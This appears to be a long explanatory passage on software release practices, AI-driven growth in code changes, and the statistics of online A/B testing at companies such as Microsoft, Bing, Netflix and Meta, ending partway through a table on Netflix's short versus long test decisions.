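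Automatic records avoid the problem of self-reporting. CircleCI, whose service builds and tests code for other companies, analyzed more than 28 million automated runs for its 2026 report. Average throughput rose 59% in a year, but most of the gain went to the top 5% of teams, according to daily.dev's *5 key takeaways from the 2026 State of Software Delivery*. In the conference talk *Don't Panic*, Meiss (2026) puts the increase at 4% for the median team and zero for the bottom quarter. The median team's activity on feature branches, where developers work on code before merging it into the main version, grew by 15%. This activity grew much faster than the team's overall throughput, which suggests that the extra code was piling up before release.

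According to daily.dev, the report also found that AI-generated code broke more often and took longer to fix. But a failed automated test may have stopped a faulty change before any user saw it, so CircleCI's records are better evidence about the flow of code than about harm to users.

Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, merged about 2,500 code changes a day in May 2026 and more than 30,000 a day in September, according to figures that Coelho quotes. Git, the standard system for storing and combining code, could not handle the volume, so the company had to replace it. At the music service Spotify, monthly merged changes more than doubled, according to InfoQ's *Spotify More Than Doubled Monthly Code Changes as AI Accelerated Development* (2026). Spotify responded by reviewing its quality controls and changing its testing, monitoring and ability to roll back releases.

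Spotify would need to do this because more changes bring more failures unless the failure rate falls. If a company doubles its changes and the same share fail, it has twice as many failures. If the failure rate also rises from 5% to 6%, it has 2.4 times as many. To keep the total disruption to users from growing, the company would have to halve its original failure rate, shorten each failure, or limit each failure to fewer users.

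Late in 2025, DORA was still telling visitors to its website to wait for the next survey (DORA, 2025). In September 2026, it announced that it would run no survey and publish no annual report that year, according to *DORA Is Pausing the Survey* (Circei, 2026), so there will be no DORA survey evidence for 2026. DORA is moving toward interviews and observation, partly because a yearly survey is too slow to keep up with AI. Circei's company sells a competing way of measuring developers' work, but he considers the pause a loss because DORA offered a comparison that did not come from a vendor of such tools.

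The latest survey is already out of date on how people use AI. In mid-2025, 61% of respondents had never used "agent mode", in which AI makes changes largely unsupervised. Becker and colleagues at METR consider the data from their newer experiment unreliable, mainly because many developers now refuse to take part if they might have to work without AI. Their absence probably makes the tools look less helpful than they are. The early-2025 experiment that found a slowdown is therefore a poor guide to how AI affects developers' speed today.

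### How much is established

The best-supported claim is that frequent releases and good quality can coexist, even in a large and growing company. DORA's surveys and Facebook's records, which have different weaknesses, both support it. Evidence from Firefox supports it only for releases every few weeks.

Automated testing and deployment probably also help teams recover faster. The mechanism is simple, and the correlation between frequent deployment and quick recovery has been one of DORA's most consistent results. But a team could get much of this benefit from being able to release at any time, without releasing many times a day.

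The evidence that more frequent releases reduce the total number of faults is weak. DORA's failure rates cannot show whether the total falls, and the company records mostly show no change. The evidence that frequent releases make a company more profitable or successful is weaker still, since it depends on correlations between people's descriptions of their own organizations. Many of these companies run thousands of randomized experiments on their users, but no one appears to have tested this second claim by randomly assigning comparable teams to release at different speeds.

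The evidence so far suggests that with AI-written code, more changes lead to more failures unless testing, review and rollback also improve. DORA's surveys are fairly consistent on the direction of this effect, but its size is unknown, and the tools have changed a lot since the last survey.

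## How does an online experiment reach a verdict?

Randomly assigning users to different versions of a product gives companies much stronger evidence about a single change than DORA has about frequent releases, but companies can still misread that evidence. In *A Dirty Dozen*, Dmitriev, Gupta and colleagues (2017) describe twelve ways teams at Microsoft misinterpreted metrics, and warn that acting on such mistakes could cost the business millions of dollars.

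### Could the difference be chance?

In the online shop's test, with 500,000 people in each group, "Continue" raised the order rate from 5% to 5.15%, an estimated treatment effect of 0.15 percentage points. If the shop repeated the test with other users, it would get a slightly different number. The standard error measures how much the estimate would typically vary from one repetition to the next:

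standard error = √(variance in control ÷ users in control + variance in treatment ÷ users in treatment)

The variance measures how much individual users differ. For a yes-or-no outcome such as placing an order, it equals *p*(1 − *p*), where *p* is the share of users who do it. Here the variance is about 0.05 × 0.95 = 0.0475 in each group, and the standard error is 0.044 percentage points.

The estimated effect is therefore 3.4 times its standard error. If the label made no difference, a gap at least this large, in either direction, would occur in about one test in 1,600. This probability, roughly 0.0006, is the p-value. By convention, a result is statistically significant if its p-value is below 0.05, which happens when the estimate is more than 1.96 standard errors from zero.

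The shop can also calculate a 95% confidence interval by going 1.96 standard errors to either side of the estimate. Such intervals contain the true effect in 95% of tests. This one runs from 0.06 to 0.24 points, so "Continue" very probably raises orders, but the increase could be as small as 1.3% or as large as 4.7%.

### How many users does a test need?

Power is the probability that a test will detect an effect of a given size if the effect is real. Companies usually aim for 80%. Suppose that before the test, the shop hoped orders would rise from 5% to 5.25% and did not care about anything smaller. Kohavi, Deng and Vermeer (2022), in *A/B Testing Intuition Busters*, give a rule of thumb for the number of users in each of two equal groups:

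*n* = 16 × variance ÷ (smallest effect)²

The shop would need 16 × 0.0475 ÷ 0.0025² = 121,600, or about 122,000 users per group.

The number 16 comes from combining significance with power. A significant estimate must be at least 1.96 standard errors above zero. If the true effect were exactly that large, the estimate would fall short half the time, so the power would be 50%. A true effect 0.84 standard errors larger raises the power to 80%. The smallest effect must therefore equal 1.96 + 0.84 = 2.8 standard errors. With two equal groups, the standard error is √(2 × variance ÷ *n*), and solving for *n* gives a multiplier of 2 × 2.8², or 15.7.

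Because the formula squares the effect, detecting an effect half as large takes four times as many users. To detect a rise of 0.125 points, the shop would need about 486,000 users per group, close to the 500,000 it used. With only 122,000 per group, it would have had about a 40% chance of detecting a true effect of 0.15 points. An estimate from a test that small must exceed 0.17 points to be significant, so any significant gain would have exaggerated the true effect, a problem statisticians call the winner's curse.

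Kohavi and colleagues discuss an extreme case from GuessTheTest, a website that collects A/B tests. A new landing page had apparently raised the conversion rate, the share of visits that end in the desired action, by 337%. Three of the 82 visitors to the old page converted, compared with 12 of the 75 visitors to the new one, and the p-value was 0.009. But detecting even a 10% improvement would have taken 41,642 visitors per group. With about 80 per group, the test's power, or its chance of detecting such an improvement, was roughly 3%. The website's article reported a power of 97%, but it calculated this from the observed effect, which assumes that the surprising result is correct. The three researchers had worked with tens of thousands of tests at Airbnb, Booking.com, Amazon and Microsoft and had never seen an improvement anywhere near that size.

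### How many declared wins are false?

A p-value is calculated on the assumption that the change does nothing, so a p-value of 0.05 does not mean that the result has a 5% chance of being false. Kohavi and colleagues found versions of this misreading in books on A/B testing and in a vendor's documentation. The chance that a declared win is false also depends on how many of the company's ideas work.

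Suppose a company tests 1,000 ideas with 80% power. An idea with no effect has a 2.5% chance of a false win, because 5% of tests of such ideas give misleading results, split equally between apparent gains and losses.

| | If 10% of ideas work | If 33% of ideas work |
|---|---|---|
| Ideas that work | 100 | 330 |
| True wins (80% of these) | 80 | 264 |
| Ideas with no effect | 900 | 670 |
| False wins (2.5% of these) | 22.5 | 16.75 |
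| Share of declared wins that are false | 22% | 6% |

The last row is the false positive risk. If *s* is the share of ideas that work, the general formula is:

false positive risk = 0.025(1 − *s*) ÷ [0.025(1 − *s*) + power × *s*]

The success rates in both columns fall within the range that large companies have published. Low power makes the problem much worse. If 10% of ideas work and power is only 20%, more than half of the declared wins are false.

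If the company in the first column used a stricter p-value threshold of 0.01, it would have 4.5 false wins instead of 22.5, and the risk would drop to about 5%. But it would need about 50% more users to keep its power at 80%. Repeating only the doubtful tests requires fewer extra users. In a comment on the paper, Kohavi says that Airbnb's search team set its threshold at 0.01 and repeated any test with a p-value between 0.01 and 0.10. Kohavi and Chen propose a related procedure that extends selected experiments, which reduces false positives and adds little running time.

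### Stopping as soon as the result looks good

These formulas assume that the company judges the result once, at the planned end of the test. But staff can watch a constantly updated dashboard and stop the test as soon as the result is significant. This is called peeking, and it makes a false positive more likely. If "Continue" had no effect and the shop checked its results at five evenly spaced points, it would have about a 14% chance of seeing a significant difference at least once, or about 19% with ten checks. Johari, Pekelis and Walsh (2015), in *Always Valid Inference*, note that continuous checking can more than double the false positive rate within 10,000 observations. If the test could run forever, continuous checking would always produce a significant result eventually, even when the change had no effect.

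*p-Hacking and False Discovery in A/B Testing* (Berman, Pekelis and colleagues, 2018) examined whether companies do this, using 2,101 tests that began in April 2014 on Optimizely, a commercial testing platform. Customers could check their results and stop a test at any time. By default, the dashboard labeled a version a "winner" when it reached a threshold equivalent to significance at the 10% level. The researchers compared tests just below this threshold with tests just above it. The two groups had nearly identical results, so experimenters who ignored the threshold would have been equally likely to stop either kind.

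They estimated that 57% of the experimenters whose tests came near the threshold let the threshold determine when they stopped. This raised the share of false discoveries among their significant results from 33% to 42%. Another version of the study, *p-Hacking in A/B Testing*, reports that the share rose from 33% to 40% and that 73% of experimenters stopped just when a positive effect reached the threshold.

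Even without early stopping, a third of these discoveries would have been false. The larger cause was that around 70% of the changes had no effect. In *False Discovery in A/B Testing* (2022), Berman and Van den Bulte analyzed 2,766 experiments and found that between 18% and 25% of results significant at the 5% level were false, again mostly because so many changes had no effect.

Early stopping is not universal. In *An Investigation of p-Hacking in E-Commerce A/B Testing* (2025), Miller and Hosanagar found essentially no sign of it in 2,270 experiments by 242 firms. They studied final p-values rather than daily decisions to continue or stop, but their simulations suggest they would have noticed even a modest amount. One possible explanation is that a firm loses money by acting on a false result, whereas an academic may get a publication out of one. The Optimizely tests were also run before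 the platform changed its statistics to account for peeking, so the problem is probably smaller today than they suggest.

Sequential methods let companies check results repeatedly without raising the false positive rate above the chosen level. Johari and colleagues developed one that went into commercial use in January 2015. It continually updates a ratio that compares how well the data fit a range of possible effects with how well they fit no effect. If the change does nothing, the ratio has at most a 5% chance of ever reaching 20, so a company can declare a result as soon as it reaches 20 and keep the false positive rate at or below 5%. However, the method is less likely to detect a real effect than one that plans its checks in advance.

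*Let Them Peek* (Perini, Garrard and colleagues, 2026) describes a method with planned checks at Meta. Every day from the fifth onward, the method estimates the probability that the test would succeed if it ran to the end, and stops the test if that probability is very high or very low. Applied to about 2,000 Meta experiments, it cut the average length from 14 days to about eight. Some tests would take longer, because those that stay inconclusive run until day 17.

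Most of the time saved by stopping experiments early may come from abandoning ideas rather than launching them. The software company Atlassian compared 46 experiments with the fixed-length tests it would otherwise have run. Ho and Thomas (2026), in *Sequential Probability Ratio Test using Z-Statistics (SPRT-z)*, report that 38 of the experiments stopped because the hoped-for effect looked unlikely. The median experiment needed 45.5% fewer users than planned, but ten needed more, and one of those needed 3.4 times as many. Nobody knows the true effects of the 46 changes, so these figures don't measure how often the verdicts were right.

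A sequential method makes it statistically valid to stop an experiment early, but the estimated effect still tends to be too high after an early win. Researchers at Meta and Atlassian recommend a separate correction to the estimate before reporting it.

### Many metrics and many ways to analyze them

A team that looks at 20 unrelated metrics has a 64% chance (1 − 0.95<sup>20</sup>) of finding at least one significant difference when the change has no effect on any of them. Analyzing the same metric in several ways causes the same problem. Kohavi and colleagues recall a team that announced a significant gain in a key business metric at an executive review, although the official results showed no significant gain. The gain became significant only after the team turned on an option to remove extreme values. The researchers recommend that companies standardize their analysis and record any exceptions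 before a test begins.

The main remedy for multiple metrics is to choose the overall evaluation criterion in advance and treat surprises elsewhere as ideas for another test. A company that wants to draw conclusions from all 20 metrics can divide the significance threshold by 20, but it would then need nearly twice as many users to keep 80% power on each metric. *Design of Bayesian A/B Tests Controlling False Discovery Rates and Power* (2023) favors a less strict rule, which limits the expected share of false results among the significant ones, because many A/B tests already have too little power. Strict corrections are especially risky for guardrail metrics because they make real harm easier to miss, even as they reduce false alarms.

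### Missing users

Before looking at any results, a company should check that the groups are the size it planned. When MSN, Microsoft's news site, increased the number of cards in an image carousel from 12 to 16, measured engagement unexpectedly fell. Microsoft's *Diagnosing Sample Ratio Mismatch in A/B Testing* explains that some people used the new carousel so much that the site's bot filter removed them from the data. After the team fixed this, the results showed that the larger carousel significantly increased engagement.

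Even a small imbalance between the groups can distort a result. Suppose the shop had counted 500,000 users in the control group but only 496,000 in the treatment group. Chance would produce a split at least this uneven, 50.2% to 49.8%, in fewer than one test in 10,000. If 1,000 of the 4,000 missing users had placed orders, the order rate for "Continue" would appear to be 4.99% instead of 5.15%, and the measured gain would disappear.

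Microsoft compares the planned and actual group sizes with a chi-square test, and withholds a test's results if the p-value is below 0.0005. About 6% of its A/B tests had such a mismatch, according to one analysis. The check doesn't identify the cause, which could be a faulty assignment program, lost data or, as at MSN, the success of the change itself.

Deliberately unequal groups cause a different problem. Kohavi and colleagues simulated a metric like nights booked on a travel site, where most visitors book nothing and a few book a lot. Both groups had the same product, so any drop the test detected was false. Comparing 10% of users with the other 90%, instead of with another 10%, raised the rate of false drops from about 2.4% to 5.4%. This is another reason to use equal comparison groups in a staged rollout, even though most users are still on the old version.

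### Novelty and noise

People may use a feature more at first because it is new. Suppose "Continue" raised the shop's order rate by 0.3 points in the first week and had no effect in the second. The average effect over both weeks would be 0.15 points, although the lasting effect was zero. Users may also need time to get used to a change, so early results can make it look worse than it is.

Teams usually deal with novelty by plotting the effect against the number of days since each user first saw the change, and extending the test until the line levels off. The shop could also look separately at new customers, who never saw the old button. Sequential methods do not solve this problem, because they correct for chance and novelty is a real, temporary effect. A test that stops after five days might measure mostly the novelty effect.

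Other metrics vary so much between users that even a big test cannot detect a worthwhile effect. Spending is a typical example. But much of the variation existed before the test, because people who spent a lot last month tend to spend a lot this month. The shop can remove the part that past spending predicts:

adjusted spending = spending − θ × (past spending − average past spending)

Here θ is the slope of the line that best predicts current spending from past spending. If the correlation between the two is *r*, the adjustment multiplies the variance by 1 − *r*². A correlation of 0.7 therefore cuts both the variance and the number of users needed by about half. The past data must come from before the test, when the new label could not have affected them. This technique is widely known as CUPED, short for "controlled experiment using pre-experiment data". It does not reduce the variance for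 new users, because they have no past data. *Anytime-Valid Linear Models and Regression Adjusted Causal Inference in Randomized Experiments* (2022) combines this kind of adjustment with sequential testing.

### Combining measures into one criterion

All of these remedies help a company measure a metric more reliably, but the company still has to decide what to measure. A change often improves some measures and worsens others, so many companies combine several into an overall evaluation criterion.

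The simplest way is to put everything in the same unit, such as money. Suppose the shop earns $10 on each order that a customer keeps, while a returned order earns nothing and costs $5 in postage. Its criterion could be $10 for every order minus $15 for every return. "Continue" brought in 750 extra orders. With 300 extra returns the shop would be $3,000 better off, but with more than 500 it would lose money. Choosing the weights forces managers to decide before the test how much of one outcome they would give up for another. The weights also reflect only the effects that someone thought to count, which here include postage but not the time a customer spends on a return.

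The measure closest to a company's goal may also be too insensitive to use alone. Netflix cares about whether subscribers stay, but most changes to its product affect this too little for an ordinary test to detect. Changes in viewing are easier to detect, though they matter less. Chou (2026), in *Blending Proxy Metrics with a North Star*, proposes a weighted average of the estimated effects on the two kinds of measure:

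blended effect = *a* × effect on the sensitive measure + (1 − *a*) × effect on the main goal

Chou estimates the best weight, *a*, from past experiments. It is higher if changes that improved the sensitive measure also tended to improve the main goal. It falls as the test gets larger, and in an infinitely large test the decision would depend only on the main goal. In Chou's simulations, decisions based on the blend achieved more than decisions based on either measure alone. The method assumes that the company has chosen the right main goal, since every other measure is judged by how well it tracks that goal.

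### Guardrails and the absence of detected harm

To set a guardrail, a company has to choose the largest deterioration it would accept (the threshold) and a rule for deciding whether a change has stayed within it.

Suppose 1% of the shop's customers normally contact support, and managers would tolerate a rise of up to 0.05 percentage points. The shop runs its test with 122,000 users per group and sees a rise of 0.03 points. The standard error is 0.04 points, so the rise is far from statistically significant, and the team might report that the new label did not affect support contacts. But the 95% confidence interval runs from a fall of 0.05 points to a rise of 0.11, so the data are compatible with no harm and also with more than twice the harm managers would accept.

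The shop could block a change only if the test detects significant harm, or it could launch a change only if the test rules out harm above the threshold. The second approach is called a non-inferiority test. The two rules can give opposite answers:

| 95% interval for the change in support contacts (points) | Rule 1: block if harm is significant | Rule 2: launch if a rise above 0.05 is ruled out |
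|---|---|---|
| −0.05 to +0.11 | Launch | Do not launch yet |
| −0.03 to +0.03 | Launch | Launch |
| +0.01 to +0.04 | Block | Launch |

In the first row, the test is too small to show whether the change is safe. In the last row, the harm is almost certainly real but smaller than managers said they would tolerate.

With the first rule, a small or noisy test makes approval easier because it is less likely to detect anything. The second rule requires the team to collect enough data to rule out harm, which can take a very large number of users. If the label has no effect on support contacts, the shop would need 16 × 0.0099 ÷ 0.0005², or about 634,000 users per group, for an 80% chance of ruling out a rise above 0.05 points. That is more than five times as many as it needed to detect the hoped-for rise in orders, and for rarer harms the number soon becomes impractical.

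Calculating power afterwards from the observed effect does not solve this problem. Kohavi and colleagues show that a non-significant result always gives a power of at most about 50%, so the calculation adds nothing to the p-value. The shop should instead work out, before the test, the smallest rise in support contacts it could detect. With 122,000 users per group, that is about 0.11 percentage points, or 11% more contacts.

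Stopping early weakens guardrails further. If users arrive at a steady rate, ending a 14-day test on day eight makes every confidence interval about a third wider. Perini and colleagues observe that staff at Meta often delay acting on an early verdict so that the guardrail metrics can settle. The researchers would prefer an automated agent to enforce the stop, because a team that ignores a signal to abandon a change gives that change more chances to produce a false win. They acknowledge, however, that delaying a launch after an early success does not raise the false positive rate. A company that wants more evidence about harm can therefore wait for it, though it gives up some of the days that early stopping would have saved.

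## What have companies gained from running thousands of experiments?

Companies that test their ideas have mostly learned that their staff cannot tell in advance which ideas will work. At Microsoft, only about a third of tested ideas improved the metric they were meant to improve. Another third made no detectable difference, and the last third made the metric worse.

### How often ideas succeed

Kohavi and colleagues list success rates from several companies, as do Colson, Sibley and Spiegel (2021) in *The Sobering Truth about the Impact of your Business Ideas*. They trace the figures to company staff and to books by Mike Moran (2007), Jim Manzi (2012) and Stefan Thomke (2020).

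| Company or product | Ideas that succeeded | First published |
|---|---|---|
| Microsoft | about 33% | by its own staff, 2009 |
| Bing | 15% | by its own staff, 2014 |
| Netflix | 10% | Moran, 2007 |
| Google Ads | 10% | Manzi, 2012 |
| Google | 3.9% | Thomke, 2020 |
| Booking.com | 10% | Thomke, 2020 |
| Airbnb search | 8% | Kohavi and colleagues, 2022, with Airbnb's permission |

Kohavi and Thomke give a success rate of 10% to 20% for both Google and Bing. All these rates are rough. Companies count successes in different ways, which may be why the two Google figures in the table differ so much. A "failed" idea may also have a real benefit that is too small for the test to detect. And companies mostly test what is easy to test, such as wording and page layout, so the rates may not apply to decisions like opening an office abroad.

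A company's success rate can be low because its product is already good, rather than because its staff have bad ideas. Colson and his coauthors compare improving a product to climbing a hill in fog. Near the bottom, a step in almost any direction leads up, but near the top most steps lead down. Bing's engineers had already made most of the obvious improvements, so they would succeed less often than a team working on a new product.

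A company that doesn't test its ideas will launch the failures along with the successes. If Microsoft's harmful ideas did about as much damage as its helpful ones did good, the company would have gained nothing by launching them all.

### The headline that waited six months

In 2012 a Bing employee suggested lengthening ad headlines by adding the first line of the text below them. Managers gave the idea a low priority among hundreds of proposals, so nobody worked on it for more than six months. Then a developer noticed that it would take only a few days to program and started an A/B test.

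Within hours, Bing's system sent an alert that revenue was too high. Such alerts usually mean a bug, such as software that records the same revenue twice, but this increase was real. Revenue had risen by 12%, which was worth more than $100 million a year in the United States alone, and Bing's main measures of user experience had not significantly worsened. Bing repeated the experiment several times over a long period, according to *Introduction and Motivation*, so luck is very unlikely to explain the result. At that rate, the six-month delay cost Microsoft at least $50 million in revenue.

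Managers had much higher hopes for a plan to show content from Facebook and Twitter beside Bing's search results. Microsoft spent more than $25 million on it, then abandoned it when about two years of experiments had shown no significant benefit.

Kohavi and his coauthors chose these examples because they are surprising. Bing runs more than 10,000 experiments a year but finds a simple change as valuable as the longer headlines only once every few years.

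Companies can also use experiments to estimate how much an improvement would be worth before paying for it. Bing deliberately slowed its pages for some users and found that every 100 milliseconds changed revenue by 0.6%. Bing's yearly revenue was over $3 billion, so a 100-millisecond speedup would bring in about $18 million a year, enough to pay for a sizable team.

### Do companies that experiment do better?

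Kohavi and Thomke credit experiments with raising Bing's revenue per search by 10% to 25% a year. They also say the resulting changes were the major reason Bing's share of US searches on personal computers rose from 8% in 2009 to 23% in 2017. But Kohavi was in charge of experimentation at Microsoft, and nobody can observe how Bing would have done without the experiments. In a 2021 Optimizely survey of 808 companies, about half said experiments had raised their revenue by 10% over time. Optimizely had an interest in that answer, and the companies estimated their own gains.

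The best evidence covering many companies comes from *Experimentation and Startup Performance* (Koning, Hasan and Chatterji, 2019). They followed 35,918 technology startups for 173 weeks, from April 2015 to July 2018. They used one commercial database to see when each startup had A/B testing software on its website, and another for estimates of the site's weekly page views. About 17% of the startups used such software at some point.

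Startups that tested had far more page views than those that didn't, but most of that difference had other causes. Each row of the table adds one adjustment to those in the rows above.

| Adjustment | Effect on the logarithm of page views | Page views with testing software |
|---|---|---|
| Week only | 2.802 | about 16 times as many |
| Fixed differences between startups | 0.464 | 59% more |
| Number of other web tools in use | 0.118 | 13% more |
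| Each startup's own growth trend | 0.085 | 9% more |

The paper gives these effects as 280%, 46%, 12% and 8.5% by treating the logarithms as percentages. This approximation is close for small effects but greatly understates large ones.

The second row compares each startup with itself, with and without the software, which removes the influence of anything that stayed the same, such as the founders' education. The third row also adjusts for the number of other tools each startup used, because startups tend to install testing software when they are adding other tools too. This adjustment removed three-quarters of the remaining effect. Adjusting for things the researchers could not measure, such as a new marketing manager or a bigger advertising budget, might shrink it further.

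Two checks support the view that testing itself increased page views. Among the 4,645 startups that began testing during the study, page views showed no upward trend in the year before, so these companies weren't already growing. The gain took about a year to appear. The researchers also ran the same analysis on online font libraries, which should hardly affect growth, and found no effect after the first three adjustments. However, a startup may well install testing software because it has just decided to focus on growth, which wouldn't lead it to install a font library.

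The published version, *Experimentation and Start-up Performance* (2022), reports that the improvement was 30% to 100% after a year of use. The two versions' estimates differ so much that the size of the effect clearly depends on the method. A modest benefit seems likely, but the software was not randomly assigned to startups, and the researchers could not see whether the startups ran any tests, or which ones.

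The benefit also varied by age, and in the 2019 version it was clear only for startups more than about five years old. Young startups that adopted testing became more likely to have weeks with no page views. Koning and colleagues interpret this as "failing fast", meaning founders saw that their idea was hopeless and moved on. That may be a good outcome for the founders, but the data can't show whether the abandoned ideas were hopeless.

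### A few big winners or many small ones

A company with a limited number of users can run a few large tests, which detect small improvements, or many small ones, which let it try more ideas. Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2018) showed in *A/B Testing* that the better choice depends on how common very large effects are.

Suppose the chance that an idea's true effect exceeds *x* is proportional to *x*<sup>−α</sup>, at least for large *x*. If α is 4, effects above 2% are one-sixteenth as common as effects above 1%. If α is 1, they are half as common. A distribution with a low α has a "fat tail", which means that a few ideas with very large effects account for much of the total value.

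The researchers give a rough argument for what follows. A cautious company launches only ideas whose measured effect is many standard errors above average. The standard error shrinks with the square root of *n*, the number of users in the test, so the smallest effect that the company can reliably detect is proportional to 1/√*n*. Adding up the value of all the effects above that cutoff gives, for small tests:

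value of a test ∝ *n*<sup>(α − 1)/2</sup>

How a company should allocate users depends on whether α is below or above 3. When α is below 3, the exponent is less than 1, so each additional user adds less value than the one before, and the company should spread its users over more ideas. When α is above 3, a very small test is almost useless, and the company should concentrate its users on its best ideas. For example, dividing one test's users among four equally promising ideas multiplies the total value by about 3.6 when α is 1.15 but halves it when α is 4.

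At Bing, α was about 1.15. This estimate comes from 1,466 experiments and a metric called the success rate, the share of searches in which users found what they were looking for. The researchers' model implies these results for 1,000 ideas, if the effects of different ideas add up:

| What Bing does with 1,000 ideas | Expected change in success rate |
|---|---|
| Launches all of them without testing | −1.1% |
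| Tests each on 1 million users | about +3.5% |
| Tests each on 20 million users | +4.6% |
| Knows every true effect | +6% |

Bing's staff estimated that a 1% improvement was worth hundreds of millions of dollars, which suggests that experiments are very valuable to Bing. Much of their value comes from stopping bad ideas, because the average idea was slightly harmful.

Bing's average test had about 20 million users, but a test with a twentieth as many users would keep about three-quarters of the value. The researchers estimate that testing 20% more ideas on the same total number of users would increase the gains by about 18%. Bing could easily find the extra ideas, because in some areas it was rejecting about 20% of ideas after preliminary checks that predicted test results poorly. Marketing BS's *The inequality of A/B testing* quotes a later version of the paper, in which the top 2% of ideas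 produced 74.8% of the gains.

Other large companies may be in the same position. In *Empirical Bayes Estimation of Treatment Effects with Many A/B Tests*, Azevedo, Deng and colleagues (2019) cite evidence of fat tails at Facebook and eBay, but they warn against applying the result to small companies or new products without checking their data first.

The result may not hold even for all of Bing's metrics. For two measures of long-run use, the estimates of α were about 3.8 and 4, which would favor large tests. Bing's engineers considered these measures more important than the success rate, but relied on short-run metrics for most launch decisions because the long-run ones rarely changed. The model also uses a single metric to value each idea. Smaller tests would make it harder to rule out harm to guardrail metrics, and the estimated gains don't account for that.

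### Why the gains add up to too much

A company that adds up the measured gains from all the changes it launched will usually overestimate the total. This bias, known as the winner's curse, arises because a company is more likely to launch a change when chance inflated its test result.

Suppose the true effects of the online shop's ideas follow a bell curve around zero. The best estimate of an idea's true effect is then:

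measured effect × variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + standard error²)

If the true effects have the same variance as the noise in the tests, the shop should halve every measured gain. Twenty launched changes with measured gains of 0.5% each would appear to add up to 10%, but the shop should expect about 5%.

A company could reveal the gap by withholding all twenty changes from some customers for a year. If the difference were only 4%, luck might not be the whole explanation. Some gains may have faded, and two changes may have attracted the same customers.

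The problem is serious at companies that run many tests of small changes. *Evaluating Decision Rules Across Many Weak Experiments* (2025), which deals with Netflix's thousands of tests a year, warns that simply adding up the measured gains from past tests can severely overstate the total. It recommends choosing the winner with one part of a test's data and measuring its gain with the rest. That way, the luck that helped a version win does not also inflate the estimate of its gain.

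Several hundred people on Bing's search relevance team share the goal of improving one metric by 2% a year. When an idea succeeds in a test, they test the final version again and count only the second result toward the 2%. This keeps luck in the first test from inflating the total, though the team still has to assume that the separate gains add up.

Repeating every successful test requires many users. *Breaking the Winner's Curse with Bayesian Hybrid Shrinkage* (2026) calls large-scale replication prohibitively expensive and proposes correcting the estimates with information from past experiments instead. The right correction depends on the tail of the distribution of true effects. With data like Bing's, Azevedo and colleagues would greatly reduce the estimate of a barely significant gain, because most ideas do very little and luck is the likelier explanation. They would hardly change the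 estimate of a very large gain, because a fat tail makes it more likely to be real. Halving both estimates, as in the bell-curve example, would be wrong.

Inflated estimates affect a company's budgets and bonuses more than its choice of what to launch. *Valuing Winners* (2026) distinguishes between picking the best of many new options and testing a challenger against a version the company has already optimized. When a company must pick one of several options measured with equal precision, correcting the estimates usually lowers the expected gain without changing which option ranks first. But when the company could also keep its current version, the correction may show that a change isn't worth the trouble.

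How much evidence a company should require before launching a change depends on what the change costs. In Azevedo and colleagues' example based on Bing, a change that costs nothing to build and maintain is worth launching if its measured gain is at least 0.47 standard errors above zero, far below the 1.96 usually required for statistical significance. If the change costs as much as a 0.01% gain in quality is worth, the threshold rises to 2.39 standard errors.

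### Does testing favor small, safe changes?

Google once tested 41 shades of blue on its search results pages, which frustrated its lead visual designer. Critics of A/B testing worry that it encourages this kind of tinkering rather than bold ideas. Kohavi, Tang and Xu agree that most improvements to key metrics are small, between 0.1% and 2%. They also report that complete redesigns often do worse than the old site.

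Those redesigns may really have been worse, but a short test can also reject a redesign that users would have come to prefer. Some changes have no effect until they are large enough. For example, a slightly better offer to drivers on a ride-hailing app may attract too few drivers to shorten riders' waits.

Defenders of testing reply that many small gains add up, as they did at Bing. The longer headlines show that even a change that takes little work to build can have a very large effect. Microsoft also tested slightly darker text colors on Bing, doubted the good result, and repeated the test on 32 million users. The results were similar, and Microsoft estimated the gain at more than $10 million a year.

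The startup study offers some evidence that testing doesn't stop companies from trying new things. Startups that used testing software introduced 9% to 18% more products, and according to the 2022 version, they used tests as part of a broader strategy, not just for one-off small changes. But the researchers counted launches by searching news headlines for "introduces" and "launches", which can't show whether a product was bold or just another version of an old one.

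The fat-tails result is an argument for taking more risks. If a few ideas produce most of the gains, a company should want unusual proposals even if they are worse on average, because testing lets it drop the bad ones before they reach all users. But the Bing data can't show whether frequent testing discourages people from making such proposals. The data also exclude tests that ran for more than four weeks, which often involved ideas engineers expected to be valuable.

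The critics are probably right about companies that give every idea the same two weeks and judge it by the same metric. Kohavi, Tang and Xu recommend spending most effort on improving the current product but always testing a few radical ideas, in longer and larger experiments. They expect most of these ideas to fail and hope the rare successes will make up for the failures. They also advise against dropping a strategy after one bad result, because each test covers only one way of carrying it out.

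## Do short experiments predict long-run effects?

A company typically tests a change for a few weeks at most and then keeps it for years. The short test usually shows the correct direction of the long-run effect, but the estimated size can be off by a factor of three. For a few kinds of change, such as lowering the quality of what users see, the direction can also be wrong.

The 2026 workshop paper by Sigerson and colleagues gives the fullest account of what companies know about this problem. Its standard example is a change to the algorithm that ranks posts in a feed. The company counts clicks, likes and return visits for seven days, and wants to know how the change will affect the number of daily active users six months later. As in this example, "long-run effects" in this research are nearly always effects on the business. Even a perfect forecast of daily users would not show whether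 a change is good for the people who use the product.

### The reassuring evidence

Most workshop participants did not think it was a common problem for a short-run gain to become a long-run loss, or vice versa. They suspected that published research exaggerates how common these reversals are, because a reversal is more interesting than a result that holds up. Microsoft staff reported in 2012 that they could not find an experiment with a significant result in one direction that later became significant in the other. This strict definition excludes significant gains that turned into losses too small to detect.

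Effects change in size much more often than they change direction. At Pinterest, a test of badging (marking the app's icon to draw people back) raised daily active users by 7% at first, but the gain later shrank to 2.5%. Pinterest would have been right to launch the badges after a short test, but it would have expected nearly three times the benefit it got.

Effects can also grow over time. Several platforms keep some users on a roughly chronological feed instead of one ranked by predicted engagement. *What We Know About Using Non-Engagement Signals in Content Ranking* (Cunningham, Pandey and colleagues, 2024) reports that these users spend substantially less time on the platform and are less likely to stay, and that the difference lasts for months or years. In one Facebook test, time spent was down 3% after ten days and still falling when the test ended.

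The most systematic evidence comes from Netflix. In *Evaluating the Surrogate Index as a Decision-Making Tool Using 200 A/B Tests*, Zhang, Zhao and colleagues (2023) examined tests of 1,098 new versions of Netflix's personalization algorithms. They compared the launch decisions Netflix would have made from a prediction based on the first 14 days with those it would have made after 63 days. In both cases, Netflix would launch a version only if it had a significant positive effect. The decisions matched about 95% of the time.

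This figure is less impressive than it sounds, because most versions fail either way. Of the versions that looked like winners at two weeks, 79% were winners at two months. Of the versions that won at two months, the two-week prediction had picked out 65%. For 1,000 versions, these percentages imply roughly the following:

| | Launch at two months | Don't launch at two months |
|---|---|---|
| Launch at two weeks | 62 | 17 |
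| Don't launch at two weeks | 33 | 888 |

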